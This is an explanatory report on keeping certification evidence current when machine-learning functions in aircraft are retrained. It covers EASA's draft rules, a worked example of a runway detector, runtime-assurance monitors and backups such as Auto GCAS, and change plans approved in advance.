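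EASA's W-shaped process stops before operations, but its concept paper covers continuous safety assessment in a separate chapter. Part 21 also already requires manufacturers to collect and analyse service data, and to report and investigate potentially unsafe conditions. If EASA finds a condition unsafe, it decides what operators must do and by when. But these duties were designed for faults, and they include no method for turning thousands of ordinary approaches into training data.

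A joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing its own machine learning development lifecycle. Christensen and colleagues compared a 2021 draft of one chapter with their framework and found the two compatible.

| | EASA's W | German framework | SAE and EUROCAE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with | Requirements for the trained part | Concept of operations | System requirements |
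| Ordinary hardware and software | Separate V | Separate V | Same process as the trained part |
| What it prescribes | Steps and objectives | The W's steps, with more before and after | Objectives and outputs, but no particular process |
| Ends with | Verification of the trained part | Monitoring, then another round | Verification against system requirements |

The draft gives more detail on how to build the model and covers only offline learning. The finished standard will be ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a follow-up to the German framework, gives 2026 as the expected publication date. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, a University of the Witwatersrand paper published in May 2026, still describes the standard as under development.

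### The update loop

The next table lists the steps of the whole loop in order. Christensen and colleagues provide the outline, and the Witwatersrand paper adds drift detection and oversight of retraining. Dataset versioning and silent running are common practice in machine learning outside aviation.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record operations | Sensor data, model outputs, aircraft position | Records marked with the software version | Busy routes and difficult cases dominate the records |
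| Detect problems | Records, limits of the design domain | An alert about a place, condition or trend | Nobody knows the right answer, or the event is too rare |
| Decide what to do | The alert and its cause | A decision to retrain, repair, restrict or wait | The team retrains a model when a sensor is at fault |
| Version the data | Old dataset, new records, labels | A numbered dataset that nobody may alter | Near-copies of the same picture end up in both training and testing |
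| Retrain offline | Dataset, training program, settings | A frozen file of parameters | The model gets worse elsewhere |
| Verify again | New model, reserved data, aircraft computer | Test results for each condition | A good average hides a bad condition |
| Run silently | Live data, old and new models | A list of disagreements | Both models make the same mistake |
| Release | Evidence and approval | A numbered software part | Some aircraft have an untested combination |
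| Inform people | The changes and their effects | Notices to the authority, airlines and pilots | The notice gives only the average improvement |
| Monitor | Records from the new version | A new baseline | The alarm limits still suit the old model |

### A detector that misses a pale runway

Suppose each of an airline's 60 aircraft has a camera and a model that outlines the runway on the pilots' display. The pilots still look for the runway themselves, and the software is Level C. EASA's concept paper would initially keep machine-learning components out of Levels A and B. On at least 97% of approaches, the model must outline the runway by the time the aircraft is three nautical miles from it. The results in this example are invented.

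The airline starts flying to an airport where a pale concrete runway lies in pale sand. In the first month, the detector misses the runway on 12 of 60 approaches there. At all the other airports combined, it misses the runway on 179 of 8,940 approaches. The new airport raises the fleet's miss rate only from 2.0% to 2.1%, well within the permitted 3%, so an engineer who watches only the fleet average will not notice the problem.

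The Witwatersrand paper proposes monitoring at the level of the model, the system and the aircraft fleet. Monitoring each model would record 12 misses separately, and only the fleet data would show that they happened at the same airport. But if the airline serves 300 airports and checks each one separately every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per check, engineers will receive about 15 false alarms a month, so they need a stricter threshold. At an airport with two flights a week, the detector could then perform just as badly for months before there was enough data to show it.

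A monitor that checks the design domain might not help either, because the new airport is within all the domain's limits on visibility, time of day, runway width and slope. The domain doesn't list the contrast between the runway and the ground. EASA notes that monitoring the limits can be fairly simple for a few numbers but much harder for pictures, and suggests a program that estimates how much an input differs from the training data. Such a program might flag the sand, or it might accept the sand because it resembles snow.

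### Getting the records off the aircraft

Engineers can count misses only if they know where the runway was in each picture. They can calculate this from the runway's surveyed position and the aircraft's position and orientation. An error of 0.1 degrees in the measured orientation moves the expected outline by about 10 metres at three nautical miles, which is tolerable for a runway 45 metres wide. But if someone jams satellite navigation, the calculated runway positions may be wrong, and pilots may need the camera most at such times.

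The camera takes ten pictures a second, or 3,000 over a five-minute approach. At 2 megabytes each, that makes 6 gigabytes per approach and 1.8 terabytes a day across the fleet's 300 daily approaches. The aircraft therefore has to keep a selection and send it over the airport's network after landing. If it keeps only the pictures that gave the model low confidence, it loses those in which the model was confident but wrong. A better selection includes a random 1% of all pictures and every picture in which the outline disagrees with the calculated position.

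Pilots can also unintentionally bias the data. If crews switch the outline off at airports where it works badly, the airline collects the least data from the airports it most needs to learn about. The camera and the model should therefore keep recording when the display is off.

The date and flight number of a picture identify the crew, even though the camera points outside. In the EU, airlines that fly aeroplanes above 27,000 kilograms must already analyse flight data, in non-punitive programmes that protect the source of the data. Airlines usually agree the details with pilots' representatives. Sending the data to a manufacturer to train a model is a new use, so it probably needs a new agreement. To protect the crew's identity, a trusted person at the airline could hold the only list that links records to flights. Christensen and colleagues mention the privacy of passengers and the operating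 company, but not that of pilots. They leave open how to transfer the data securely and how much of it the developers need.

### Deciding whether to retrain

Engineers find that three of the 12 misses came from a dirty lens on one aircraft, which a mechanic can clean. The other nine came from the lack of contrast. EASA distinguishes uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, which can never be removed completely. Its examples of missing knowledge include training data that do not cover the whole design domain and an incomplete definition of that domain. The pale runway is an example of both, so retraining should help.

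The correct label for a picture can change even if the scene looks the same. If an airport temporarily uses a taxiway as a runway, old pictures of it have the wrong label until it reverts to a taxiway. A note to pilots would be better than a new model, because the model would reach the fleet after the taxiway had returned to normal use.

The manufacturer also has to judge whether the misses could be unsafe and need reporting. In the meantime, the airline can tell its crews not to use the outline at the new airport. This takes a day and gives the engineers time to do the rest of the work properly.

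### New data and a new model

The engineers first add contrast to the design domain. The German follow-up paper recommends organising an operational domain into scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects, with a permitted range for each attribute. It considers a domain complete only if no safety-relevant attribute is missing. When applied to a collision avoidance system, the method produced a more detailed design domain than earlier work on the same task. It makes gaps easier to see, but it cannot guarantee that engineers will identify a condition such as pale sand before an airline encounters it.

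Each added attribute also makes the domain harder to cover. Eight attributes, each divided into five ranges, give 390,625 combinations, and a ninth raises the number to almost two million. Christensen and colleagues consider it straightforward to generate tests from the ranges but difficult to determine how much of the domain the tests cover. They also cite the finding of EASA's MLEAP project that nobody can judge whether data are complete and representative without knowing how common each phenomenon really is.

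After three months, the airline has records of 180 approaches to the new airport. The records contain hundreds of thousands of pictures, but consecutive pictures are almost identical, so the engineers divide the data by approach, using 120 approaches for training and 60 for testing. They also obtain pictures from two other airports with pale ground and use one of them only for testing. With data from only one airport, the model might learn to recognise that airport, perhaps from a nearby building, and still miss a pale runway elsewhere.

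They freeze the result as dataset 8 and record where each picture came from, how it got its label, and which software version the aircraft was running. They retrain the model on the ground because EASA's draft rules would for now prevent safety-related AI from learning in service, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

The engineers then test the new model on the reserved pictures from the pale airports and on 2,000 older approaches from the rest of the network.

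| Model | Old misses corrected | New misses | Total misses in 2,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 (in service) | – | – | 40 |
| First attempt at version 8 | 22 | 6 | 24 |
| Second attempt at version 8 | 17 | 2 | 25 |

Five of the six new misses in the first attempt are on wet runways at night. The engineers return to the data step, add more pictures taken in those conditions and train again. The second attempt misses one more runway in total, but it fails on far fewer approaches that used to work, so they choose it. They also change the requirement so that the 97% applies to each airport as well as to the average. They then repeat the tests on the aircraft's computer.

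### Running the new model silently

In silent parallel running, the new model receives the same live pictures as the old one, but its output goes only to a recorder. The pilots still see the old model's outline. This lets engineers learn how the new model performs in real operations without exposing passengers to its errors.

EASA's 2024 concept paper calls for an overlap period when an organisation introduces AI into aviation training, to check that the AI performs safely. The list containing this note has no equivalent for aircraft systems. The proposed Issue 03 would also let systems run in "shadow operations" to gather real-world data, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft.

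The traffic at the new airport determines how long the silent run must last. Three months provide another 180 approaches. If the new model misses the runway at most once, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate there is at most 2.6%, which meets the requirement. With two misses, the limit rises to 3.5%, so the engineers need at least 30 more approaches without another miss.

Reviewers do not have time to check every picture from the fleet, so they start with those on which the two models disagree. They must also check a random sample of the rest, because both models may miss the same runway. Extreme weather may not occur during the run.

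A model running silently on an aircraft is new software, so it needs approval and its own partition, requirements that web companies rarely face. For a model that outlines the runway, engineers could instead replay recorded pictures on the ground, if the aircraft had saved enough of them. Both methods are weaker for a model that steers, because its steering would have put the aircraft in a slightly different place and changed the next picture. Neither method shows how pilots react to the new model's outputs.

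### Telling people what changed

Once the authority has approved version 8, mechanics can load it like any other software part. The people who depend on it then need to know what has changed. In September, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific authorities that transparency means giving users, organisations and authorities the information they need to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. The amount of explanation should suit the situation. An explanation for the runway detector might look like this.

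| | Authority | Airline | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | New parameters, same program, and every test result that differs | New part number and affected aircraft | The outline now works at the new airport |
| Why | Investigation of the 12 misses and the options considered | Summary of the cause | The old version often missed pale runways |
| On what data | Sources, labels, gaps and reserved tests, open to inspection | Whether its own flights contributed, and how crews stay anonymous | Available on request |
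| New limits | Revised design domain and its weakest regions | Changes to manuals and training | The outline may appear late on wet runways at night |

The last row matters most to pilots because it shows the one condition in which a pilot who trusted the old version could be wrong to trust the new one. A notice saying only that the new version makes 38% fewer errors would be accurate, since misses fell from 40 to 25, but it would omit that condition.

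In this table, "why" refers to the reason for retraining the model. The manufacturer can give that reason and show that the misses have become rarer, but it usually cannot explain how the new parameters produce a particular outline. Manufacturers may want to keep their training data secret from competitors, which is a reason to give the authority access to the data instead of publishing them.

After version 8 is released, the airline can reverse the roles and run version 7 silently for a few months. If version 8 misses a runway that version 7 detects, the engineers learn of it without waiting for a pilot's report. They also have to recalculate the alarm limits, because a miss rate that was normal for version 7 could be a warning sign for version 8.

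### Keeping the assurance case current

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a broad claim, such as "the runway detector is acceptably safe", into smaller claims until specific evidence supports each one. If engineers record which dataset, model and computer each piece of evidence depends on, a tool can mark the affected claims whenever one of these changes. An engineer then confirms each marked claim, finds new evidence for it or withdraws it.

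| Claim | After the first month at the new airport | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The training data cover the design domain | False, because contrast was missing | Needs new evidence |
| The detector outlines the runway on 97% of approaches | True on average, false at the new airport | Needs new evidence |
| The computer processes each picture in time | Still holds | Holds if the model's structure is the same |
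| Pilots notice when the outline is missing | Still holds | Needs review, because misses now occur in other conditions |
| Nobody can load an altered file unnoticed | Still holds | Still holds |

In the middle column, the claim about the training data became false when the airline opened a new route, even though the software had not changed. The tool therefore has to receive monitoring results as well as new software versions.

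Marking claims saves less work for a retrained model than for edited code, because every claim about what the detector recognises needs new evidence after each retraining. The tool also relies on recorded dependencies, so it could not have marked a claim about contrast if nobody had written down that the detector needs it.

The Witwatersrand paper emphasises traceable evidence for every phase and iteration of a model's life, all connected by the safety case, also called an assurance case. Its six interviewees, who included avionics, certification and machine learning specialists, agreed that in-service monitoring is needed, and one proposed a permanent "assurance auditor". The paper warns that without clearer guidance, companies could retrain and redeploy models with too little oversight. Its framework is conceptual, and it leaves pilot projects to later research.

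The closest thing to an aviation trial is work by the company Daedalean, which applied the W-shaped process with EASA to visual landing guidance and to detecting other aircraft. Christensen and colleagues write that the work largely confirmed the process for AI that assists pilots. But the first of the two reports on this work did not cover changes to a model after certification, and the second left out changes after the type certificate.

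## Independent monitors and backup functions that limit what an update can do

Retraining a model weakens most of the evidence about its behaviour, so some engineers base the safety argument on other parts of the system. In an approach called runtime assurance, they pair the model with a monitor and a backup that rarely change. The monitor hands control to the backup while the backup can still recover the aircraft. This works best when sensors can reliably measure how close the aircraft is to danger and a simple manoeuvre can take it to safety.

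### From Simplex to an aviation standard

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, a design for updating software while a machine keeps running. Owners of factories and weapon systems often kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production or cause an accident. Having several computers vote on each command did not help, because new software on one of three computers is outvoted and has no effect, while a mistake in new software on two of them wins the vote.

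Simplex lets the old and new controllers give different commands, as long as both keep the machine within its safety limits. The new controller first runs on live data while the system monitors its output without using it, as in the silent run of a retrained runway detector. It then takes over, with a safety controller ready to replace it. In a demonstration, software balanced a pendulum upright while spectators inserted bugs of their choice, and new versions could improve the control but not make it worse. A pendulum is an easy case, because a sensor can measure its angle directly and engineers know how to write a simple controller for it.

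The standards body ASTM turned the idea into an aviation standard, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft but expects it may also suit crewed ones. In the standard, a "complex function" is any function that has not gone through accepted aviation development practices, such as DO-178C. Four trusted parts surround this function. The table shows how they keep a cargo drone above a minimum height.

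| Part | What it does | Example on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data before the other parts use it | Rejects a height that disagrees with the other sensors |
| Safety monitor | Detects when the aircraft or the function nears a limit | Calculates whether the drone can still level off in time |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one command | Disconnects the complex function |
| Recovery function (the backup) | Keeps the aircraft safe | Levels the wings and climbs |

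The system protects the aircraft only in conditions where the monitor can detect the problem and the backup can handle it. If engineers have verified the monitor up to 60 metres per second but the backup only up to 50, the aircraft may not fly faster than 50 metres per second while the complex function controls it.

ASTM lists faster updates among the benefits of run-time assurance, because engineers can upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes. That is true of the monitor and backup if the new version stays within the conditions for which they were verified. Somebody still has to check that it does and approve it as a new configuration.

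### When the monitor has to hand over

A monitor that waits until the aircraft reaches a limit will usually act too late. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish allowed states, in which nothing has gone wrong yet, from safe states, in which the controller can keep the aircraft within its limits from then on. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit the wall, but it is not in a safe state because it cannot stop in time. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover the aircraft, allowing for the time that detection and switching take.

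Suppose the drone must stay at least 100 metres above the ground. The backup can accelerate it upwards at *a* = 5 metres per second squared, and detection and switching together take *t* = 1 second. During that second, the faulty function may accelerate the drone downwards at up to *b* = 5 metres per second squared. If the drone is initially descending at *v* metres per second, it can lose up to *vt* + *bt*²/2 metres before the backup takes over, and another (*v* + *bt*)²/(2*a*) metres before it levels off.

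| Descent rate (m/s) | Height lost before the backup acts (m) | Height lost while levelling off (m) | Height at which to hand over (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 135 |
| 20 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 185 |
| 30 | 32.5 | 122.5 | 255 |

If the old version never descended faster than 20 metres per second, engineers might have set a fixed threshold of 185 metres. An updated version that descends at 30 metres per second could then drop to 30 metres before the backup levels the aircraft off, even though the monitor has not changed. A threshold that depends on the descent rate avoids this problem, provided the backup also works at the higher speed.

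The calculation also depends on how well the model matches the aircraft. If ice or a heavy load cuts the backup's upward acceleration from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, a drone that hands over at 185 metres while descending at 20 metres per second will break the limit by about 16 metres. Engineers therefore add a margin, but a larger margin makes the backup take over more often when nothing is wrong.

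Two variations relax parts of the original design. Some systems adjust an unsafe command just enough to make it safe instead of switching to a separate controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Even the backup could then be a trained model, but the safety argument would depend more on the checks and the aircraft model they use.

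### How much a monitor lowers the failure rate

If the complex function fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 10,000, undetected failures occur once in 10 million hours (1,000 × 10,000). That rate would meet the guideline for a hazardous failure condition, but it is a hundred times too high for a catastrophic one.

This calculation explains much of the appeal of monitors and backups for frequent releases. Showing directly that each new version fails less than once in 10 million hours would take 30 million failure-free hours, while showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 hours takes only 3,000. The 60 aircraft in the earlier airline trial would fly 3,000 hours in six days.

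However, the monitor's miss rate also needs evidence. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one failure in 10,000, engineers would have to see it catch about 30,000 failures in a row. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours of service. Engineers therefore have to create failures deliberately, and the result applies to real failures only to the extent that the artificial ones resemble them.

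The backup can also fail. If it fails in one activation out of 1,000, problems that the monitor detects would still endanger the aircraft about once in a million hours. That is ten times as often as problems the monitor misses, so improving the monitor alone would reduce the risk only slightly.

### How an update can break the calculation

The monitor's miss rate depends on the mix of failures, and retraining can change that mix. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, the new version fails half as often as the old one, but 1% of its failures are of a kind the monitor was not designed to detect.

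| Per million flight hours | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous failures | 1,000 | 500 |
| Failures the monitor cannot detect | 0 | 5 |
| Other failures it misses, at 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total undetected | 0.1 | 5.05 |

Undetected failures now occur about once in 198,000 hours instead of once in 10 million. This makes the aircraft about 50 times less safe in this respect, even though the new version looks twice as reliable in tests of the complex function.

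A monitor's vulnerability to this problem depends on what it checks. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describes four kinds of monitor, and retraining affects them differently.

| What the monitor checks | Example | Effect of retraining the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether a picture resembles the training data | The comparison changes with the training data |
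| The model's internal activity | Patterns that engineers have linked to poor results | The old patterns may mean nothing in the new model |
| Outputs | Whether a steering command exceeds a limit | The limit still holds, but new errors may fall within it |
| The state of the aircraft | Distance from the taxiway's centre line | The check still holds if the conditions of use stay the same |

Monitoring the state of the aircraft is the best choice for a function that changes often, because the monitor can detect that the aircraft has moved off the centre line whatever error caused it. The monitor still needs its own measurements, because if it uses the same camera as the model, a dirty lens may mislead both.

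An update can also make the system less safe by triggering the backup more often. Suppose the backup fails once in 100,000 activations. If it activates once per 1,000 hours, it fails once in 100 million hours. If a new version flies closer to the limits and triggers the backup every ten hours, it fails once in a million hours. Pilots may also lose confidence in a system that keeps interrupting them and switch it off. ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent frequent switching back and forth. A pipeline could run the old and new versions through the same simulated flights and reject a new version that triggers the backup noticeably more often.

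### Taxiing and collision-avoidance trials

Cofer's presentation describes a system in which a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and this estimate guides the steering. Three monitors make the same estimate by different means, using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. The system relies on whichever monitor currently has the smallest expected error, and it commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt.

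The backup can keep an aircraft on the pavement by stopping it, but a stationary aircraft on a runway is a danger to others. The "slow" command addresses this problem by shortening the stopping distance and giving the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Engineers used formal specifications to generate the software that chooses the monitor and the command, with a proof that the software is correct.

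To provoke failures, the team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. According to the research programme's website, Assured Autonomy, the system is based on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The presentation shows that the design can work in individual runs, but it gives no failure rate.

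*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration with a test aircraft and a second aircraft playing the intruder. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a way to avoid the intruder. The runtime assurance software predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed the separation and chose a plan. The scenarios included a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network. Separate mathematical analysis of the collision-avoidance network found a case in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Such an analysis can give engineers realistic failures for testing a monitor.

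### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best operational evidence for this approach comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. Auto GCAS monitors the pilot's flying instead of the output of a complex software function. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

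In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, so it lost about 900 feet for each second that recovery was delayed. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that it can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths caused by flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Israel will install it on F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit it to two more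 aircraft types.

Auto GCAS is a monitor that can stay the same while the function it protects changes. The Air Force can put a different student in the cockpit every day without changing the system, because its limits depend on the aircraft and the terrain, not on the pilot. The number of saves cannot be used to find the miss rate for the earlier calculation, because it leaves out collisions the system failed to prevent. It also leaves out needless activations, although Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, says the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision.

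### Flight tests and research since 2025

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests on the X-62A of a system that adjusts unsafe commands instead of switching to a separate controller. The system enforced limits on g-forces, altitude and the area in which the aircraft could fly, separately and in combination. According to the paper, it kept the aircraft safe throughout extensive testing and changed the pilot's commands as little as possible. The tests support using the method to enforce physical limits, but they provide little evidence of how an updated AI function would behave, because a human pilot gave the commands.

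Much of the protection can also come from outside the monitor, as other plans for the same aircraft show. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a planned formation flight controlled by a neural network. The plan sets a minimum altitude that rules out hitting the ground and requires every scenario to be simulated first. If anything unforeseen happens, the pilots of both aircraft take over and end the test. An airline cannot place these restrictions on its flights.

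*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) addresses functions whose measurements are uncertain. In its simulated taxiing task, a network assigns each camera picture to one of 15 possible aircraft states. A statistical method called conformal prediction turns the network's answer into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A shield then permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set.

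The statistical guarantee holds only if new pictures resemble those that engineers used to calibrate the method. If they chose a probability of 99% and the camera took ten pictures a second, the true state would be outside the set about once every ten seconds on average. Engineers would have to repeat the calibration after each retraining, so this shield changes more often than Auto GCAS does.

### Functions that a monitor cannot protect well

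For some functions, engineers can't define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the trained model, a concern Cofer raises.

| Function | Limit that a monitor can check | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Staying above terrain | Height and distance from mapped ground | Climb |
| Taxiing | Distance from the centre line | Slow down or stop |
| Landing by camera | Position relative to the runway, if another source provides it | Go around, if there is enough fuel |
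| Rejecting a take-off | Speed and known faults | Stop or continue, depending on the situation |
| Advising pilots on where to divert | Fuel and runway length, but not the quality of the advice | The pilots' own judgement |

Perception is especially difficult during landing. A monitor can compare the runway in the camera image with the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, but not when the signal is jammed. A second camera model might make the same mistakes as the first. Going around is a good backup early in an approach, but the aircraft still has to land. If fuel is low and every suitable airport is in fog, going around again no longer makes the flight safe.

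During take-off, the backup action can be either to stop or to continue, and the wrong choice can cause an accident. The aircraft can normally stop on the runway up to a calculated decision speed, but above that speed it should normally continue, even after an engine failure. If a monitor triggers a stop a few seconds late, the aircraft could run off the end of the runway.

Bad advice may not break any physical limit. Suppose a program recommends an airport that has a long enough runway and is within range, but leaves out a closer one with better medical facilities for a sick passenger. A monitor can confirm that the fuel and runway are sufficient, but judging the recommendation requires much of the knowledge the program was supposed to provide. The pilots can overrule the recommendation, but only if they notice the omission. An update that makes bad advice sound more convincing could make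 the pilots less effective as a backup.

### Whether the complex part needs less assurance

Supporters of runtime assurance often argue that engineers can develop the complex function to a lower assurance level if the monitor and backup meet the higher one. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to write the standard, give only the requirement for the monitor and backup. If a function would need Level A, everything that limits it needs Level A too. The backup may perform less well than the complex function, but it must work safely in all the conditions in which that function operates.

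Neural controllers may be impossible to certify by themselves, so *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) considers how to argue for a design with independent monitors and backup functions under the military criteria in MIL-HDBK-516C. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes runtime assurance as a way to limit a learned controller's authority without making the controller fully verifiable.

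The argument is sound if the complex function and the monitor fail independently, but the complex function still needs some assurance. ARP4754A, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, already lets designers lower the assurance level of one part if an independent part protects against its errors. For a catastrophic failure condition, one part can drop as low as Level C if the other stays at Level A. A Level C model inside a Level A monitor and backup also seems to fit EASA's plan to keep machine learning out of Levels A and B at first.

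The effect of losing the complex function also sets a minimum for its reliability. If a fleet of 6,000 aircraft flies 60,000 hours a day and the function fails once in 1,000 hours, the backup takes over 60 times a day. That may be acceptable if the backup only changes a route slightly. But if it makes an airliner break off its landing, the extra work for crews and controllers is itself a hazard, and the function has to be much more reliable than the minimum from the monitor calculation.

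ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to compensate for a poorly designed complex function. If an update raises the function's failure rate from once in 1,000 hours to once in 10 hours, undetected failures become a hundred times as common even if the monitor works as before. A manufacturer therefore has to measure each version's failure rate, look for new kinds of failure and count how often the new software triggers the backup. These tests are much smaller than full Level A verification, and a pipeline can run most of them.

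## Draft rules for AI updates, and change plans approved in advance

Even with a good monitor and backup, somebody has to approve each new version of an AI function before airlines use it. EASA's draft rules would let manufacturers retrain a model on the ground and install the result as a controlled change, but would ban models that keep learning in service. As of September 2026, EASA had not proposed how its rules on approving aircraft designs would apply to these changes. One option is a change plan that the authority approves with the original product. The plan would list the changes the manufacturer may make later and how to verify each one. US medical regulators already accept such plans.

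### EASA's first proposal

EASA published its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the draft covers AI that learns from data, with or without labelled examples. It applies to the first two levels of AI authority listed below.

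| EASA's AI level | Role of the AI | Possible example | In NPA 2025-07? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports a person's perception or decisions | Outlines the runway on a display | Yes |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Flies a new route that the pilot can cancel | Yes |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Lands a cargo drone by itself | No |

These levels are separate from the software levels in DO-178C. A runway detector at AI Level 1 could still need Level C software, because EASA also considers how much harm an error could do.

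EASA told Halldale that, under the draft, engineers would train models offline and introduce new ones through "controlled and documented change processes". Companies would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records. EASA would also limit how critical an AI function may be at first, and its concept paper would initially exclude machine learning from software Levels A and B.

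The companies' choice of indicators will matter a lot, because a fleet average can hide a problem at a single airport, as it did with the pale runway.

Comments on the draft closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that on 10 September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the draft as awaiting responses to those comments. For 2026, EASA planned a second proposal that would apply the general requirements to each area of aviation.

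The second proposal may matter more for updates, because the rules on who approves a design change are in Part 21. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, including the one that contains Part 21. Until EASA amends that regulation, the general rules can require changes to be controlled without settling who may approve them.

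Authorities can use special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with a novel feature that existing rules do not cover. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that certification projects were already applying the agency's AI guidance in this way. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has also drafted a special condition for machine learning. *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* explains that current specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover such systems. A manufacturer could propose a change plan as part of a special condition to test the idea on one product before general rules exist.

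### What the ban on online learning covers

A runway detector that used online learning might adjust its parameters after every approach. The example airline's 60 aircraft make 300 approaches a day, so they could produce as many new versions of the model, and each aircraft would soon have a different one. Nobody could verify each version before it flew, and an investigator might struggle to reconstruct the version involved in an incident.

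The ban would not stop aircraft from recording pictures for later training, or from running a new, frozen model in the background without acting on its output. EASA will need to define the ban carefully, because conventional programs also update numbers in flight, for example when they estimate an aircraft's weight from how it accelerates. Engineers can verify that calculation and its limits beforehand, but they cannot do this for a model that changes its own parameters without fixed bounds.

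The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Engineers can assure each version of a learned system during design, while a learning system would need assurance to continue as it operates. The FAA prefers to start with lower-risk uses and build on that experience. The roadmap is a plan of work and does not give applicants an accepted way to certify a model, so a US applicant still has to agree on the method with the FAA for each project.

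Neither authority has ruled out online learning permanently. EASA described its restriction to Halldale as the position "at this stage".

### Issue 03 and the unfinished industry standard

EASA took comments on Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper until 12 August 2026. EASA calls it the last concept paper in its current AI plan. The paper adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and AI Level 3, where the person responsible may be far away or absent.

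These additions are guidance under discussion and are not yet in the draft rules. The terms of reference base the rulemaking on the previous issue, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Approval of more independent systems may be years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Level 2 systems, or for Level 3 systems that a person can override. He gave 2050 for Level 3 systems that nobody can override.

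Reinforcement learning would also change what an update plan has to control. A model that learns by trial and reward usually trains in a simulator, so correcting the simulator's wind model could change how the AI function flies, even if the engineers didn't change the training program. The plan would have to control each simulator version much as it controls a dataset.

Manufacturers also lack a finished industry standard for developing trained models. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ED-324/ARP6983, as under development. So far, the joint committee has published a set of definitions, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), which deliberately contains no objectives or safety guidance. Until the standard is finished, a manufacturer and its authority have to agree on suitable evidence case by case, and a change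 plan would have to spell out tests it could otherwise take from the standard.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

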